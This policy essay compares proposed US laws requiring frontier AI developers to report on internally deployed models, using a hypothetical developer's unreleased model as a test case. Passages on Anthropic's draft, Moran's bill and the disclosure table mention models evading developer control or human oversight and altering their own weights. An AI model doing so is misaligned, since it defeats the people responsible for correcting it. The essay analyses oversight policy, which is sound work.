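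Developers could still redact what they publish, but Commerce would get the full text, which California only requires the company to keep. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that withheld one summary for a year could owe $365 million.

The bill's ban on false statements covers the public report on a newly deployed model but not the confidential summaries. Lying in a summary would still be a crime under section 1001, but submitting a true but misleading one probably wouldn't be.

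### Warner's bills and Cruz's objection

On 29 September, the day Trump and six companies signed the Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Senator Ted Cruz objected. A single objection defeats such a request, so nobody knows how a vote would have gone. Warner said he would keep trying, but expected Congress to be away until after the November election.

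One proposed bill would create an AI Safety Board and give the government access to a model 45 days before its release. Developers would have 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat.

Warner had introduced a different bill in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would require developers to register each frontier model and give its weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The fine for failing to comply would be at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that the bill defines a frontier model by its abilities instead of its training compute. Officials could test the model and advise the company, but they couldn't forbid the release or order a fix. Incident reporting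 was voluntary under the July bill, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), so the September bill went further on this point.

Senators had also been negotiating a broader bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

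### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the bill's main reporting duty, which falls on outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. An evaluator would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment if it found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

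Critics found Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit. To stop a dangerous model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Commerce also couldn't set standards for evaluators later. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, so under Anthropic's draft only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

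Anthropic has an understandable reason to want court review, since the government took two of its models off the market in June. But a court can review an order to stop a model even if the evaluators are licensed, and the evaluators have more effect than the court on what officials learn.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out newer ideas the company was still working on. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that even an opening offer shows Congress what a company would settle for. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft.

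| | FRONTIER Act | Warner's bills | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The calendar, an incident or a deployment | A planned release or an incident | An evaluator finding an imminent danger |
| What officials get | Risk summaries, incident reports and evaluators' reports | The model itself, and incident reports | The evaluator's warning |
| Who gets it | Commerce Department | The NSA in July's version | Commerce Department |
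| Who checks | Auditors, plus licensed evaluators for the largest developers | Government testers | Registered evaluators without a licence |
| Penalty or other consequence | Up to $1 million a day per violation; Commerce can suspend a model | At least $100,000 a day in July's version | Commerce can ask a court to block the model |

### Two narrower ideas

A bill from Representative Moran covers only incidents. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, companies would have to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering a dangerous incident, and the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents. Reportable incidents include a model trying to evade human oversight and someone gaining unauthorised access to model weights.

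A framework published in October by Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is a policy proposal, not a bill. In September, the group and its allies had urged Senate leaders to require examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They warned that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They have a point, because officials who can read a report but can't act on it gain only a warning. Still, it would be hard to write a sensible standard for internal models without first knowing how companies use them.

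### What should a report on internal models contain?

None of the bills specifies in much detail what developers should disclose about internal deployments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026) does, with 15 questions. The list below shortens each question and includes the reason Charnock and colleagues give for it.

| What the developer would disclose | Why officials would want it |
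|---|---|
| How the internal model relates to public ones, for example as a distilled version | It suggests what safety training the model had, and which models shaped its successors |
| Scores on a few public tests of AI research and software skills | A jump is an early sign of automated research |
| The share of internal computing that goes to running internal models | A shift shows how fast the company is automating its work |
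| How the model's abilities differ from those of public models | The public may not know about a leap in hacking ability |
| What tasks the model does | Writing training data is riskier than routine coding |
| How long it works without human steering | More autonomy means that an accident can grow larger |
| What share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | Unreviewed changes could corrupt the next model |
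| What safeguards the company uses | Outsiders can judge whether they are adequate |
| How it has tried to defeat those safeguards | An untested monitor may not work |
| Scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | The safeguards should match the danger |
| Which uses the company forbids | The answer shows whether it has thought about risks such as a model altering its own weights |
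| What rules and reporting channels staff have | Employees need a way to raise concerns |
| Which worrying behaviours it watches for, and its planned response | Outsiders can see whether it is ready for trouble |
| How often it reviews these practices | Internal models change continuously |
| Who can use the model | A few insiders could misuse a powerful system |

If companies will answer only some of these questions, Charnock and colleagues would start with those about differences between internal and public models, safeguards, worrying behaviours and human review of training changes. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. A separate report would work better for this than a system card, which appears only with a release and may omit work that didn't contribute to the released model.

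Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at any time, but gave this a lower priority. That seems a mistake, because an official who gets careful answers about three models may not know that there is a fourth. With a list of models, she could ask the other questions herself. Providing the list would take companies almost no extra work, since Charnock and colleagues expect them to compile an inventory anyway before they can file a first report.

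They also acknowledge that officials would struggle to verify the answers. Outside inspection can help. With the consent of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR has examined their most capable internal models for a single report on the risks of internal use.

### One hidden model, every scheme

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, starts training L5 on 1 April with a new method. Its staff in San Francisco begin using the model for research on 1 August. Larkspur never releases L5, nothing goes wrong, and the company is big enough to fall under every law's strictest rules. Suppose also that every scheme below is in force.

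The table gives two versions of the story. In one, L5 takes 2 × 10^26 operations. In the other, the new method cuts this to 9 × 10^25 and the finished model is just as good.

| Scheme | L5 takes 2 × 10^26 operations | L5 takes 9 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The revoked 2023 scheme, with its proposed quarterly reports | Mid-January, as a plan | Only if officials ask about smaller models |
| A new survey under section 705 | When Commerce sends one that covers L5 | The same |
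| Testing by CAISI or UK AISI | Only if Larkspur offers L5 | The same |
| The June 2026 framework | Only if Larkspur offers L5, since it has no release date | The same |
| The Accord | Never; reports go to Larkspur's board | Never |
| The White House's incident statement, or Moran's bill | Never, without an incident | Never, without an incident |
| California's law, and New York's if staff there use L5 | A summary by 30 September, which needn't mention L5 | No duty |
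| The EU's AI Act | Almost certainly never | Almost certainly never |
| FRONTIER Act | A similar summary by 30 September; the evaluator's report by the end of January | No duty |
| Warner's bills | Never, without a release or an incident | Never, without a release or an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Only if an evaluator finds an imminent danger | The same, if the draft covers a model that size |
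| The October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation | Probably, on whatever date the law sets | Probably, unless the law adds a compute threshold |
| Charnock and colleagues' list | 1 August, as a significant change in use | The same |

The end of January is a worst case under the FRONTIER Act, in which the evaluator filed a report just before staff started using L5 and then took the full six months to file the next one. A good evaluator would probably notice a much stronger model sooner, and would have to report within a week if L5 made an earlier finding out of date. Even so, Larkspur could have used L5 for six months before Commerce received a report on it. Under the revoked scheme, Commerce would have had notice before training began.

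The right-hand column is more worrying. Larkspur's method is the reason officials should want to know about L5, but it also puts the model below the bill's threshold. Reinforcement learning counts toward the total, so about 10^25 more operations would put L5 over the threshold, but Larkspur could stop short of that. Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, yet the bill lets Commerce raise it to keep up with them.

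Warner's July bill avoids this problem because it defines a frontier model by what the model can do, but its requirements are tied to a model's release. A law that combined his definition with the FRONTIER Act's inclusion of internal use would cover both versions of L5.

The FRONTIER Act's revenue tests would also exempt companies with no product from some duties, though these companies are the most likely to keep their best models to themselves. A start-up that had spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would have less than $50 million in revenue, so it wouldn't count even as a "large" developer. It would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't have to send summaries to the Commerce Department or use an evaluator.

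Even if officials hear about L5, they may not hear about the new method. Neither the FRONTIER Act's summaries nor Charnock and colleagues' 15 questions cover how many operations a model's training took, which would reveal the saving. The FRONTIER Act would at least let Commerce fix this by regulation, because very large developers would have to respond to each evaluation with a report that includes any further information Commerce requires. Commerce could add one line requiring them to report every internal model and the number of operations used to train it.

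### The case against mandatory reports

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry critics attacked an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act. The burden would be less the money than the demand on engineers' attention. If the reports took twenty people who cost $500,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of the minimum AI spending of a very large developer. But the engineers who can explain how Larkspur monitors L5 are the ones who should be improving the monitoring, and since internal models change all the time, a duty to report each significant change could interrupt them every week.

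Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models. They also favour matching a report's depth to how much has changed, so a quarter with few changes would need little more than a confirmation. This answers most of the objection that reporting would take up too much of engineers' time. If a company struggles to list the models running on its own computers, giving its engineers more time won't fix the underlying problem.

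Some opponents worry more about how officials would act on the reports than about the paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend even internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who misread a report could stop a leading developer's research for weeks while its Chinese competitors carried on. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge a different risk of disclosure, that rivals who learned a company had moved much of its computing to internal research might race to do the same.

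Keeping reports confidential largely addresses the concern about a race. The risk of a mistaken suspension is real, because one purpose of reporting is to let the government act. But that is a reason to limit the power to suspend, for example through quick court review. The government can already disrupt a developer with export controls, and it is more likely to overreact to a rumour than to routine reports it has been reading for a year.

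The most serious objection to mandatory reporting is security. A foreign spy now has to break into several companies, each with its own defences, but the reports would give one federal office a description of every developer's strongest models, safeguards and known weaknesses. The FRONTIER Act would send that office unredacted copies of documents that companies had redacted because they were sensitive. Warner's July bill would send the NSA the models' weights. The NSA guards secrets better than most agencies, but in 2016 and 2017 hackers published some of its hacking tools.

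How much a thief could learn from these reports depends on what the government collects. It can leave weights and training methods with the companies and ask only which models exist, how capable they are and what work they do. Those answers would not let a thief build L5. Weaknesses in safeguards are more sensitive, but officials could read about them at the company's offices. The FRONTIER Act already lets large developers require their auditors to work on the premises and limit the notes they take, and Congress could apply the same rule to officials.

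Finally, officials may not understand what they receive. Even METR's specialists came away from Anthropic with only a rough estimate of its pace, and a civil servant reading a quarterly form will know less. A number she does not fully understand may reassure her, and the company can later point out that it told the government everything.

Licensed evaluators would help, because they could explain to Commerce what a company's figures leave out. But they might grow too friendly with the companies that pay them, which is presumably why the bill orders a yearly review of their independence. Officials would also improve with practice. After asking every developer the same questions for four quarters, an analyst could notice that one company's models have gone from working alone for an hour to working alone for a week, even without knowing the true pace of research.
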